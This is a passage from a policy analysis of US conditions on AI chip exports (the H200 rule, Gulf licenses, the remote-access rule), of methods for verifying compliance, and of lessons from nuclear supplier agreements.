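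China has gone much further and built a chip industry. Hugging Face notes that US export controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production. But the United States refused to sell China its best chips and did not offer to sell them if China improved its security. China's response is therefore evidence of how a country with a huge market, its own factories and a large state budget reacts when it is refused chips. It is weak evidence about whether Thailand or Brazil would build a chip industry to avoid an audit.

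### China can set terms too

A government that turns to China to avoid American conditions may face Chinese conditions instead. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs.

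The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

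The exemptions resemble those in the US control on model weights that BIS deleted in November 2026. Both governments exempted open-weight models and let foreigners use closed models over a network. Both targeted the export of a closed model's weights, because the developer then loses control of them.

The draft makes a copy of a model's weights more attractive to recipients than a service. If the final list covered a Chinese model, China could restrict it in a foreign data center but could not take back weights that people had already downloaded. The draft would matter more if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, because the exemption for public technology would then cover only older ones. A government that built a second supply from China as insurance against Washington could still lose both supplies in a dispute between the two countries, because American law makes the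 Ascend chips risky and Chinese law could restrict access to the models.

### Why there is no clean before and after

None of these cases isolates the effect of conditions. A clear test would compare two similar groups of countries, only one of which faced a supplier's conditions. The AI Diffusion Framework might have provided one, because it put Poland and Germany in different tiers, but BIS never enforced the framework's caps.

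Buyers also look to other suppliers when access is easy. Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei in September 2026, when its government could still buy Nvidia chips without accepting any American conditions. The United States began requiring a license for advanced chips sent there more than two months later. Sizov (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Bloomberg report, cites a person familiar with the government's thinking who described the choice as purely commercial, and notes that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim does not want Malaysia to be only a consumer of foreign technology. Price, control over data and national pride may each have mattered. Fear of future American restrictions could also have played a part, in which case the possibility of conditions would have had an effect before any were imposed.

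The Gulf provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In late 2023, the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. PubAffairs Bruxelles reports that projects were then delayed, officials were frustrated, and Chinese companies offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. After the United States eased its policy in 2025, large deals went to American companies.

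That sequence fits the critics' warning, but it also fits other explanations. Huawei signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia on Arabic-language AI in 2020, long before the restrictions, and the Gulf states might have kept buying Chinese technology in any case. G42 cut its ties with Chinese firms during the strict period, the opposite of what the critics would expect. Offers of Chinese AI platforms did follow the restrictions between 2023 and 2025, but Huawei had so few chips to export that it is impossible to tell from this period how many chips Gulf buyers would have ordered from China if more had been available.

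Recent events may allow a better test. The US license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries took effect on November 19, 2026, and Huawei opened its Ascend 950 rental service to foreign customers 11 days later. Researchers could compare the five countries' orders from Huawei with those of neighbors that need no license, such as the Philippines. If orders grew at similar rates in both groups, the new supply would be the likelier cause, while faster growth in the five would suggest that the license requirement played a part. The comparison would still be flawed because BIS chose the five for their high risk of diversion, which partly reflects the business their data centers already do with China.

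## What the conditions require and whether they can be checked

A condition changes a recipient's behavior only if the supplier has a fair chance of noticing a breach, and breaches of some conditions are much easier to notice than others. BIS can use Nvidia's invoices to work out how many chips the company sold in the United States, but it has no comparable way to learn who used a cluster in Shanghai.

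The table compares four sets of US terms since 2025. The Gulf licenses are the approvals that G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain received in November 2025. Their full terms are secret.

| Condition | AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Gulf licenses, November 2025 | H200 rule for China, January 2026 | UAE rule, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft | Detailed criteria for validated end users | Yes, but unpublished | Exporter describes security at the buyer's site | None attached to the list of approved buyers |
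| Limits on users | No embargoed states or parties under sanctions | Yes, reportedly including limits on remote access by Chinese companies | No forbidden military, intelligence or weapons users | Only listed buyers and end users |
| Reporting | Accounts of all chips twice a year, plus audits | Yes, but unpublished | US sales figures, remote users and laboratory results, before shipment | None attached to the list |
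| Ownership changes | None, but embargoed states could not control the operator | None published | None | G42 and Core42 become US companies by April 6, 2027, or reapply |
| Payment | None | Investment pledges alongside the licenses | 25% import duty under a separate proclamation | Investment pledges alongside the rule |
| Safety tests of AI models | None | None published | None | None |

The framework would have required operators to ask permission before large training runs, but this requirement concerned who trained a model and where, not what the model could do. The text of the Gulf licenses is secret, so they might contain a safety test, but the Commerce Department mentioned only security and reporting. The H200 rule requires laboratory tests, but only of the chips.

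### The H200 rule

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its similar MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' analyses. The H200 does as many calculations per second as the H100 but has more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. It covers chips already on sale in the United States with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

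For these chips, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, under which officials can still refuse an application that meets every condition. The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants the chips for a data center in Indonesia, or if a seller wants to ship them to China from a third country.

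TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China have to pass through the United States first, which lets the government collect a duty on them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a proclamation by Trump put a 25% duty on chips of this class that enter the United States and then leave for customers elsewhere. Chips that support the US technology supply chain are exempt. An importer who declared an H200 at $20,000 would pay $5,000. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government charges the duty when the chips enter the country.

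To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must submit certifications with supporting data. Several of them protect US customers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any US order or take factory capacity away from chips for US users. Its shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number it has shipped to US customers. The cap applies to each product separately, so the limit for a chip such as Nvidia's H200 will stop growing once US customers have all moved on to newer chips.

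The remaining certifications concern the buyer. The exporter describes the physical security of the buyer's site and how the buyer checks its own customers. It also lists remote users located in, or with a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, the list could include nearly all of its customers.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that nobody will share model weights trained on the chips with users the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would stop Alibaba, an approved buyer, from publishing an open-weight model trained on its H200s. BIS would struggle to enforce that, because there is no reliable way to tell from a published model which chips trained it.

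Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must test a sample of the chips. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, and it may not have a financial interest in any party to the sale or a controlling owner from an embargoed state. It confirms the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed, so that an exporter cannot ship more capable chips than it described. The rule mentions only the chips' technical capabilities and functions, although the Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release that the tests verify "performance and security".

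BIS promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications. It can check those about the United States fairly easily, by examining sales records and questioning the laboratory. For those about the buyer, it relies mostly on the exporter's word, and the exporter relies on what the buyer says. ArentFox Schiff warns exporters of "certification risk", since they have to vouch for conduct they cannot observe.

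BIS may also have been in a hurry. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster. Haste would most weaken the checks on buyers, which take the longest.

### How the H200 sales ended

The United States approved chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. China then imposed its own limits, letting in the first chips only in August 2026 under import licenses granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

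By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. The exporters had described security at the buyers' facilities, so BIS may have learned little about security at the warehouses where the chips are.

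The reported stock of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. That would be $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of the sales of the 600,000 chips in that quarter, or the reported stock is too high.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on US technology, so the halt is weak evidence on whether Chinese companies found the American conditions too burdensome. The halt also weakens enforcement, because a buyer that expects no more H200s has no future deliveries to lose.

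### Visits and audits

BIS stations export control officers abroad, including in the UAE. They can visit a buyer before BIS grants a license, to see whether the business is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are there. In China they need the commerce ministry's cooperation.

An officer can check for missing chips by inspecting a random sample instead of counting every chip. Suppose G42 gave BIS the serial numbers of 35,000 chips, and an officer asked to see 300 picked at random. If 350 chips (1% of the total) were missing, the officer would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If 35 were missing, the chance would be about 26%. Sampling would therefore probably catch a large diversion but could easily miss a small one, which is tolerable because 35 chips are too few to train a frontier model.

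The bigger problem is how rarely sites would be inspected. If officers inspected one data center in five each year, and each inspection had a 95% chance of detecting that 1% of the chips were missing, the yearly chance of catching such a site would be 19%. In the earlier compliance-test example, even a 30% chance of detection was too low to deter a breach.

Private auditors could visit more often, at the operator's expense. The AI Diffusion Framework would have relied on them for its yearly security assessments. But an auditor hired by the operator has a reason to be lenient, so BIS would need rules against conflicts of interest. The H200 rule's ban on financial ties between the laboratory and the parties to the sale is a sensible model.

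An inspector can confirm on a visit where the chips are and whether the building is secure, but has to rely mostly on records to learn who used the chips last month.

### Usage records

Cloud companies already keep many of the records an inspector would want, because they need them for billing and fraud detection. The records show which chips each customer used, for how long, how the chips were connected and how much power they drew. Ansari rates checking these records as a method regulators could use now. Its main gap is that each company sees only its own customers, and it doesn't cover organizations that run their own chips.

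Software can also guess from such signals what kind of work the chips are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. When training runs are rare, though, most of the software's alarms can be false. Suppose a data center handles 1,000 large jobs, 20 of them training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs, so fewer than three in ten alarms would be right. The results also come from settings where customers had no reason to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who do.

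Electricity meters offer a check that does not depend on the operator's software. The Just Security analysts estimate that a 100-megawatt data center can power 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If an operator claimed to be running that many but its site drew only 50 megawatts for months, BIS would have good reason to visit, though the chips might be idle. Meter readings cannot distinguish AI training from weather modeling, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

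### Checking location from a distance

Location verification lets the supplier estimate a chip's location without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip in Shanghai would need more than 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi, about 6,400 kilometers away. A reply within 5 milliseconds would place the chip no more than 750 kilometers from the server.

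The method can confirm that a chip is close but cannot prove that it is far away, because a congested network also delays replies. A chip that stops replying may be broken, switched off or gone, so BIS would have to visit the site to find out. Avellar and Grunewald thought that location checks could start within about a year, which makes them the most promising early addition to inspections. Even if a chip is in the right building, a forbidden customer could still be using it.

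### Stronger hardware

Engineers have proposed building more of the checking into the chips. Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules through hardware, and describes three designs for a meter that would count a chip's operations.

The cheapest monitoring design would adapt counters that Nvidia's H100 already has, which track operations, memory traffic and power. Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined operator. A stronger design would add a separate processor in a tamper-proof casing that could follow every instruction and data transfer. This processor would be easier to protect than parts spread across the chip, but an attacker who defeated it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this design would slow the chip.

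The remaining design would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip. If the chip lacked a valid license, each block could halt essential parts of it. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. The blocks would be exposed across the chip's surface, with no single casing to enclose them all.

All three remain proposals, and Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including metering and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are also the least mature. Ansari also argues that governance hardware only needs to show inspectors evidence of tampering, as the seals used in nuclear inspections do, and does not have to be unbreakable. That standard suits an agreement with a government, which has a reputation and future deliveries to lose, but it would do little against a smuggler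 who doesn't expect to be inspected.

### How many chips go astray

Nobody knows how many chips reach forbidden users. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. With a range this wide, the United States can only guess at *p*, the chance of detection in the compliance test, and therefore at how large a penalty it needs.

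Prosecutions uncover only part of the smuggling. The smuggling ring that was caught moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 alone.

CNAS also reported in 2025 that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, which limits its ability to check conditions that rely on visits. Four of the five countries that the United States added to its license requirement in November 2026 are in that region. Each new requirement also adds work in Washington, where BIS expected the H200 rule alone to bring 100 more license applications a year.

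### Remote access

A chip can stay in its licensed building while a prohibited user rents it remotely, so counting chips or checking their location doesn't reveal this use. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100s abroad, several times CNAS's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024.

Until November 2026, most renting of restricted chips to Chinese companies was legal. BIS had held since January 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, the same view it took of software that customers use remotely, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy chips that Nvidia could not sell to Alibaba and rent Alibaba access to them.

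The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows the gap by regulating chip exports rather than rentals. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center above 12 million TPP for customers from embargoed states. Knowledge in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, as Morgan Lewis notes, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS reviews applications case by case and may approve some.

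Morrison Foerster describes three ways the rule is broader than its threshold suggests. BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Two such sites that each rented 500 H100s to Chinese companies would together supply 15.8 million TPP and need a license, although neither would need one alone. A later change of use also counts. An operator that bought chips for a local bank and then rented them to Chinese customers above the threshold would need a license at that point, even if it had not been a party to the original export. Unlike many other US export controls, the rule also has no exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of US parts.

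The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what to show users of online shops and social media. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance because TikTok relies heavily on recommendations. It also makes compliance harder to check. The same chips can train a recommender system and a language model on the same day, and a classifier built to distinguish AI training from other work might not distinguish between these two kinds of training.

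Data centers, chipmakers and exporters are responsible for much of the checking and have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Ansari considers such checks technically straightforward for a single company. A 2023 executive order directed US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Sharing information between companies is harder, but it matters because a customer refused by one provider may turn to another. Ansari describes a proposal under which providers would add up each customer's use and issue warnings as it approached a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

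The 90-day deadline for operators that already serve such customers is February 17, 2027, and companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. In its announcement, BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for a control that the Commerce Department enforces.

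The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of most of BIS's powers, to let BIS control remote access directly. The November rule applies when chips move or change use, so it gives BIS less control over rentals that began years ago and none over chips that never left the United States. A power over access would cover both and reduce the risk that a court finds BIS has exceeded its authority. If the bill does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

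### After a breach

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, or a fixed sum if that is larger, and prosecutors can seek prison sentences for deliberate violations. In 2023 the US hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei. Fines work best against companies like Seagate, which have assets in the United States and expect to keep doing business there. Even for them, fines deter less when the chance of detection is low. A reseller that diverted $10 million of chips would risk a fine of up to $20 million. With a 20% chance of getting caught, its expected fine would be at most $4 million, so if it made $5 million on the sale, it would still come out ahead on average.

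BIS can cut off supplies to a foreign company with no assets in the United States. For people and companies that help others evade the November rule, the measures it lists are temporary export bans and addition to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive US goods. Losing supplies would hurt a data center operator in the middle of an expansion far more than a fine would, but it would matter much less to a shell company set up for a single order.

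The United States can also block maintenance of chips already delivered. General Prohibition 10, the provision behind the warning about Huawei's chips, bars Nvidia from repairing chips that it knows a buyer diverted. This would weaken a cluster slowly. If 5% of its chips failed each year and the operator could not replace them, 86% would still work after three years.

To impose any of these penalties, BIS must prove or at least strongly suspect a breach, and be willing to act. BIS would find it easier to punish a reseller in Singapore than a national champion such as G42.

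### What checking a safety standard would take

Chip inspectors check facts with definite answers, such as how many chips there are and where they are. Enforcing a safety standard would also require finding out whether a developer had trained a model powerful enough to need testing, whether the tests were good, and whether the model in use was the one tested.

A data center's usage records and electricity meters can reveal a large training run, and G42's planned monitoring system might show one to US officials. But Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for the computing power they use, with no independent technical way to confirm them.

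The safety tests are harder to verify than the training. A laboratory can measure an H200's memory bandwidth and compare it with the exporter's description, but a tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model may have found a safe model or may have asked the wrong questions. If one skilled attempt in 1,000 would succeed, a tester who made 300 attempts would miss the problem about three times out of four. An inspector looking for missing chips faces similar odds when few are gone, but can sample from a complete list of serial numbers, while there is no complete list of the ways to misuse a model.

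Testers would also need the developer's cooperation. They would want to examine the model with and without its safeguards, and they would need staff who know enough about biology or computer security to recognize a dangerous answer. The UK's AI Security Institute has that expertise but cannot insist on access, as was the case with Mythos 5.1.

A passing result can also become outdated. The developer may train the model further or loosen its safeguards, and outsiders may find a way around them, as Amazon's researchers did with Claude Fable 5. To check that a developer had released the model it submitted, an inspector could compare the two models' digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the weights. Changing any weight changes the code. The inspector would need access to the developer's servers. Every legitimate update would also produce a new fingerprint, and someone would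 have to decide whether to test the model again.

The H200 rule is a partial template because it requires an independent laboratory to report before the buyer receives any chips. But the laboratory tests chips while the exporter still has them, whereas a recipient would train its model months after the chips arrived, when the supplier could no longer withhold them. To enforce a safety standard, a supplier would have to deliver chips in stages, sending each new batch only after testers had reported on the models trained with the previous one.

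Whether a recipient accepts testing could depend on who does it. Few governments would want a US laboratory to examine their national champion's best model, especially if they suspected its secrets might reach American competitors. A joint team or an institute from a third country might be easier to accept, provided Washington was willing to act on its findings. Testers would have few countries to visit, because only a handful of recipient states have, or will soon have, clusters large enough to train a frontier model.

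## Do the terms last? A comparison with nuclear supply

A company that rebuilds its data centers to satisfy American inspectors needs the terms to last long enough to recover the expense. The oldest chip agreements date from 2024, which is too recent to show whether such terms last. Civil nuclear trade has a much longer record. Since the 1950s, a few states have sold reactors, fuel and training to others that promised restraint, and political scientists have studied which of those promises were kept.

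### The nuclear bargain

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which contains a larger share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. A bomb needs either uranium enriched much further or plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and can be extracted at a reprocessing plant. A state with an enrichment or reprocessing plant can therefore make fuel for its power stations or material for weapons. A state that owns only reactors and buys its fuel abroad lacks the means to make weapons material.

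Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, members with nuclear industries agreed to help them develop nuclear power. The treaty also gives every member a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Iran has cited this right to justify its enrichment plants.

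The United States adds its own terms. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act bars major nuclear exports, such as reactors and fuel, to any country that has not signed a cooperation agreement, called a 123 agreement. The partner promises peaceful use and gives the United States a say over whether it may enrich or reprocess American material. The president sends each agreement to Congress, which has about 90 days in session to block it.

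Congress tightened these terms in 1978. Since then, US law has required a buyer to accept inspections at all its nuclear sites, including those the United States did not supply (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). Moore (2014), in *Statement Submitted to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, calls Congress the "prime mover" in creating US policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. Moore had worked on the committee's staff and had reason to think well of it, but the 1978 law supports the point.

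### India's test and the suppliers' agreement

The early bargain had a large gap, because a buyer that disliked one seller's terms could go to another. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) describes how Indian officials kept Britain, Canada, France, the United States and the Soviet Union bidding against each other. In 1955 the head of India's atomic energy commission, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow while Washington was arranging a reactor sale, and Indian officials would not say whether they had reached a deal there.

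India obtained a research reactor design from Britain and a larger reactor from Canada, for which the United States supplied 10 tons of heavy water. An American firm helped design India's reprocessing plant. India refused to put its imported facilities under IAEA inspection and never signed the NPT. In May 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor.

The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. France and West Germany resisted joining but gave way under pressure. In January 1976 the members agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that lacked them, and to require intrusive inspections if such a sale went ahead anyway. They could still compete to sell reactors. The group decides unanimously, so any one member can block an exception.

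The change affected South Korea immediately. Like India before it, South Korea wanted technology from several countries, including reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. This time the United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer in exchange for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold the reactors unless South Korea gave up the French plant. The United States also threatened to end all nuclear trade with South Korea, which began to back down in January 1976.

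The suppliers' rules grew stricter after coalition forces discovered Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991. In 1992 the group adopted the US requirement for inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear sites. But members have also bent the rules. China has sold reactors to Pakistan, which never signed the NPT, and in 2008 the group exempted India from the inspection rule that India's own nuclear test had helped to inspire.

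### The UAE accepts and Saudi Arabia resists

In 2009 the UAE signed a 123 agreement in which it gave up enrichment and reprocessing. US officials called this the "gold standard". Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* counts a later agreement with Taiwan as the only other one to meet that standard at the time. It also reports that Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, said of the label, "I really don't like this term". She thought it implied that other agreements were inadequate.

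The UAE had no enrichment industry to close and could buy fuel on the world market, so it gave up little in the short run by promising not to enrich uranium. In return, the United States promised not to give any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons more favorable terms, and to discuss changes if it did. Chip buyers have not had such a promise. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six major powers let it keep some enrichment. According to Gheorghe, the UAE then announced that it no longer felt bound by the gold standard.

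Saudi Arabia refused the same terms. Its leaders argued that they should not renounce enrichment while Iran kept it, and the crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would build a bomb if Iran did. Riyadh could also talk to France, South Korea, Russia and China. In a letter published by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group of experts recommended fitting the terms to the country, because even a looser American agreement would place some barriers in the way of a weapons program. The American and Saudi governments announced in November 2025 that they had finished negotiating a nuclear agreement, a day before the Commerce Department approved chips for the Saudi company Humain.

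The United States had less to offer by then. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) report in *The End of Inhibition* that American companies supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors on which construction had begun since 2000, while Chinese and Russian companies supplied 19. In 2014 Washington asked Vietnam to forgo enrichment and had to settle for a non-binding statement of intent, because Japan and Russia would sell reactors with fewer conditions.

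American officials have drawn the same lesson from this as supporters of wide chip sales. *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, a speech published by New Paradigms Forum, argues that a buyer does more for nonproliferation under a US agreement than under one with a competing supplier. The gold standard has also divided Washington. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2020), a research center at Columbia University, describes US requirements for nuclear cooperation as a controversial problem for the American nuclear industry. The requirements would hurt the industry less if other suppliers had the same ones.

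### What the studies found

These cases could mislead, because the countries that accepted strict terms may never have wanted weapons. Several scholars have therefore looked for patterns across all countries.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) challenged the idea behind the bargain. Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving civil help were more likely to start weapons programs and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

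Four critics replied in the same journal (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues 2010, *Correspondence*). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, offered a narrower explanation in a book that year, linking the spread of weapons to sensitive assistance, meaning enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can sell reactors fairly safely as long as they withhold a short list of items, as the suppliers' agreement and the gold standard are meant to do.

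Miller's 2017 article tested a related claim, that countries with nuclear power are more likely to seek the bomb. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a working power reactor started weapons programs at a rate of 0.17% a year, against 0.25% for those without one. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the rates became 0.51% and 0.20%, but this large gap is based on only four programs in one group and 11 in the other. Miller also ran nine statistical models, six of which controlled for countries' industry and wealth or for their politics. None showed a statistically significant effect.

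Fuhrmann's data included more than 20 countries that signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a reactor, while Miller counted only reactors whose construction had at least begun. Miller also concedes that weapons programs are so rare that the models could miss a modest effect. The safest reading is that civil nuclear help makes a bomb technically easier to build, but that the restraints surrounding a nuclear power program offset some or all of that effect.

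Miller offers evidence that two things restrain countries with power reactors from seeking nuclear weapons. First, outsiders watch them more closely. In the declassified assessments that Miller analyzed, US intelligence underestimated the weapons programs of countries with power reactors 15% of the time, and those of other countries 52% of the time. Second, countries with reactors have more to lose. At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials said that Taiwan had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

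Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains why such threats can work while appearing to fail. It covers countries from 1950 to 2000 and uses a new list of US sanctions against states seeking nuclear weapons. After Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law in the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States for trade or protection became less likely to start a weapons program, but sanctions failed to halt programs already under way.

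Counting sanctions can understate how well the threat of them works. Suppose that ten governments are tempted to build a bomb and eight depend on the United States. If the threat deters all eight, only the two that can ignore it go ahead, and Washington sanctions them to no effect. The count would then show two failures and no successes. Nicholas Miller of Brown University notes that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programs between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. His dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, argues from the case of Taiwan that a dependent state can also misjudge the threat, start a program and then abandon it when the supplier acts.

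The same bias would affect any assessment of chip agreements. The buyers that BIS punishes will mostly be those with little to lose, so a run of ineffective penalties would not prove that the threat of penalties is useless. G42 might have behaved well without the threat, so its good behavior would not prove that the threat worked.

Gheorghe attributes the slower spread of nuclear weapons mainly to control over suppliers. The article uses archives and other sources in eight languages to identify who sold each of the world's 1,699 research reactors, power reactors, and enrichment or reprocessing plants. It then compares this trade with the number of states that acquired weapons.

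| Period | Suppliers' agreement | New nuclear weapon states | New states per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 to 1974 | None | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975 to 1990 | Nuclear Suppliers Group | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991 to 2014 | The same group with stricter rules | 1, while South Africa gave its weapons up | 0.4 |

The trend fits Gheorghe's theory, but it rests on only three periods, and much else changed between them. The NPT took effect in 1970, the suppliers' group met in 1975 and Congress toughened US law in 1978, so agreement among suppliers and the threat of sanctions arrived at almost the same time, and South Korea faced both. The case histories support the theory more strongly than the table does. India and South Korea used similar methods two decades apart, but only India found sellers that would not coordinate.

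### What held the terms in place

Congress reviews nuclear cooperation agreements, known as 123 agreements, before they take effect. Lawmakers from both parties have a chance to object, which gives the agreements political protection. Chip agreements have had no such review. BIS raised the UAE's status in July 2026 by publishing a rule, and could lower it the same way. The shorter process suits a market in which a chip order is worth much less a year later, but buyers can't tell from it what the opposition party will accept.

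Treaties and binding agreements also run for a long time. NPT members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and the UAE's 123 agreement has a term of 30 years. G42's approval for chips lasts 270 days. A 30-year chip agreement would be hard to write because nobody knows which processors will matter in 2056. It would need a procedure for revising its thresholds, and if the supplier controlled that procedure, it could change the terms without breaching the agreement. Proposed AI treaties have the same problem, since their limits on training and chip ownership would need frequent revision.

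Nuclear inspection worked slowly and imperfectly. The IAEA dates from 1957, but the Soviet Union's allies at first refused to open their sites, India never accepted full inspection, and Iraq hid a program while it belonged to the NPT. Nuclear inspectors still have a physical advantage over chip inspectors, because a state that diverts uranium has less of it than its records show, while a data center that lets a forbidden customer train a model still has all its chips.

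Nuclear suppliers have repeated leverage over a buyer because a reactor runs for decades and needs new fuel every year or two. Miller found that only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 had nuclear power. A chip needs no fuel, so its supplier has to rely on obsolescence, which gives leverage only over buyers that want newer chips. Hosted models are more like fuel, since the supplier has to provide the service each time a user makes a request.

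One advantage of chips' short life is that the recipient needs a shorter commitment from its supplier. A government that buys a reactor has to trust its supplier for 40 years or more, while a data center owner may recover the cost of its chips in five. However, the buildings, power lines and trained staff will outlast several generations of chips.

Suppliers should find it easier to agree on terms for chips than for reactors, because the United States has a much larger share of the chip market. For now, it could impose conditions with the help of a few allies. That would be harder if China had chips to spare. Washington and Moscow cooperated in the 1970s because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, even among its own allies. The United States and China have no similar set of AI systems that both want to keep from everyone else. Gheorghe expects suppliers' agreements to weaken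 as rivalry among great powers grows, and cites the deadlock over admitting India and Pakistan to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The biggest difference is that nuclear suppliers could specify what they were forbidding. The UAE gave up two activities that need special plants, which inspectors can recognize. The distinction is imperfect because ordinary reactors also produce plutonium, but suppliers agreed on it and could apply it to any buyer.

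AI has no equivalent of a ban on enrichment. The same chips can train a model to design medicines or toxins, and one model can help a bank repair its software or help a criminal attack it. The AI Diffusion Framework's permission requirement for the largest training runs came closest, but it relied on a computing threshold, and better methods steadily let developers reach the same abilities with less computing. Security standards can work without an agreed line between safe and dangerous uses, because guards protect chips the same way whatever the chips are used for, but a lasting safety standard would need one.

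### When the supplier changes its mind

American nuclear promises have not always lasted either. A US company built India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, and Washington had agreed to supply its fuel for 30 years. The 1978 law then required inspections that India refused, so the US stopped its shipments, and France took over the supply in 1982. A statute makes the supplier's rules more durable, but this helps the recipient only if the statute protects its access.

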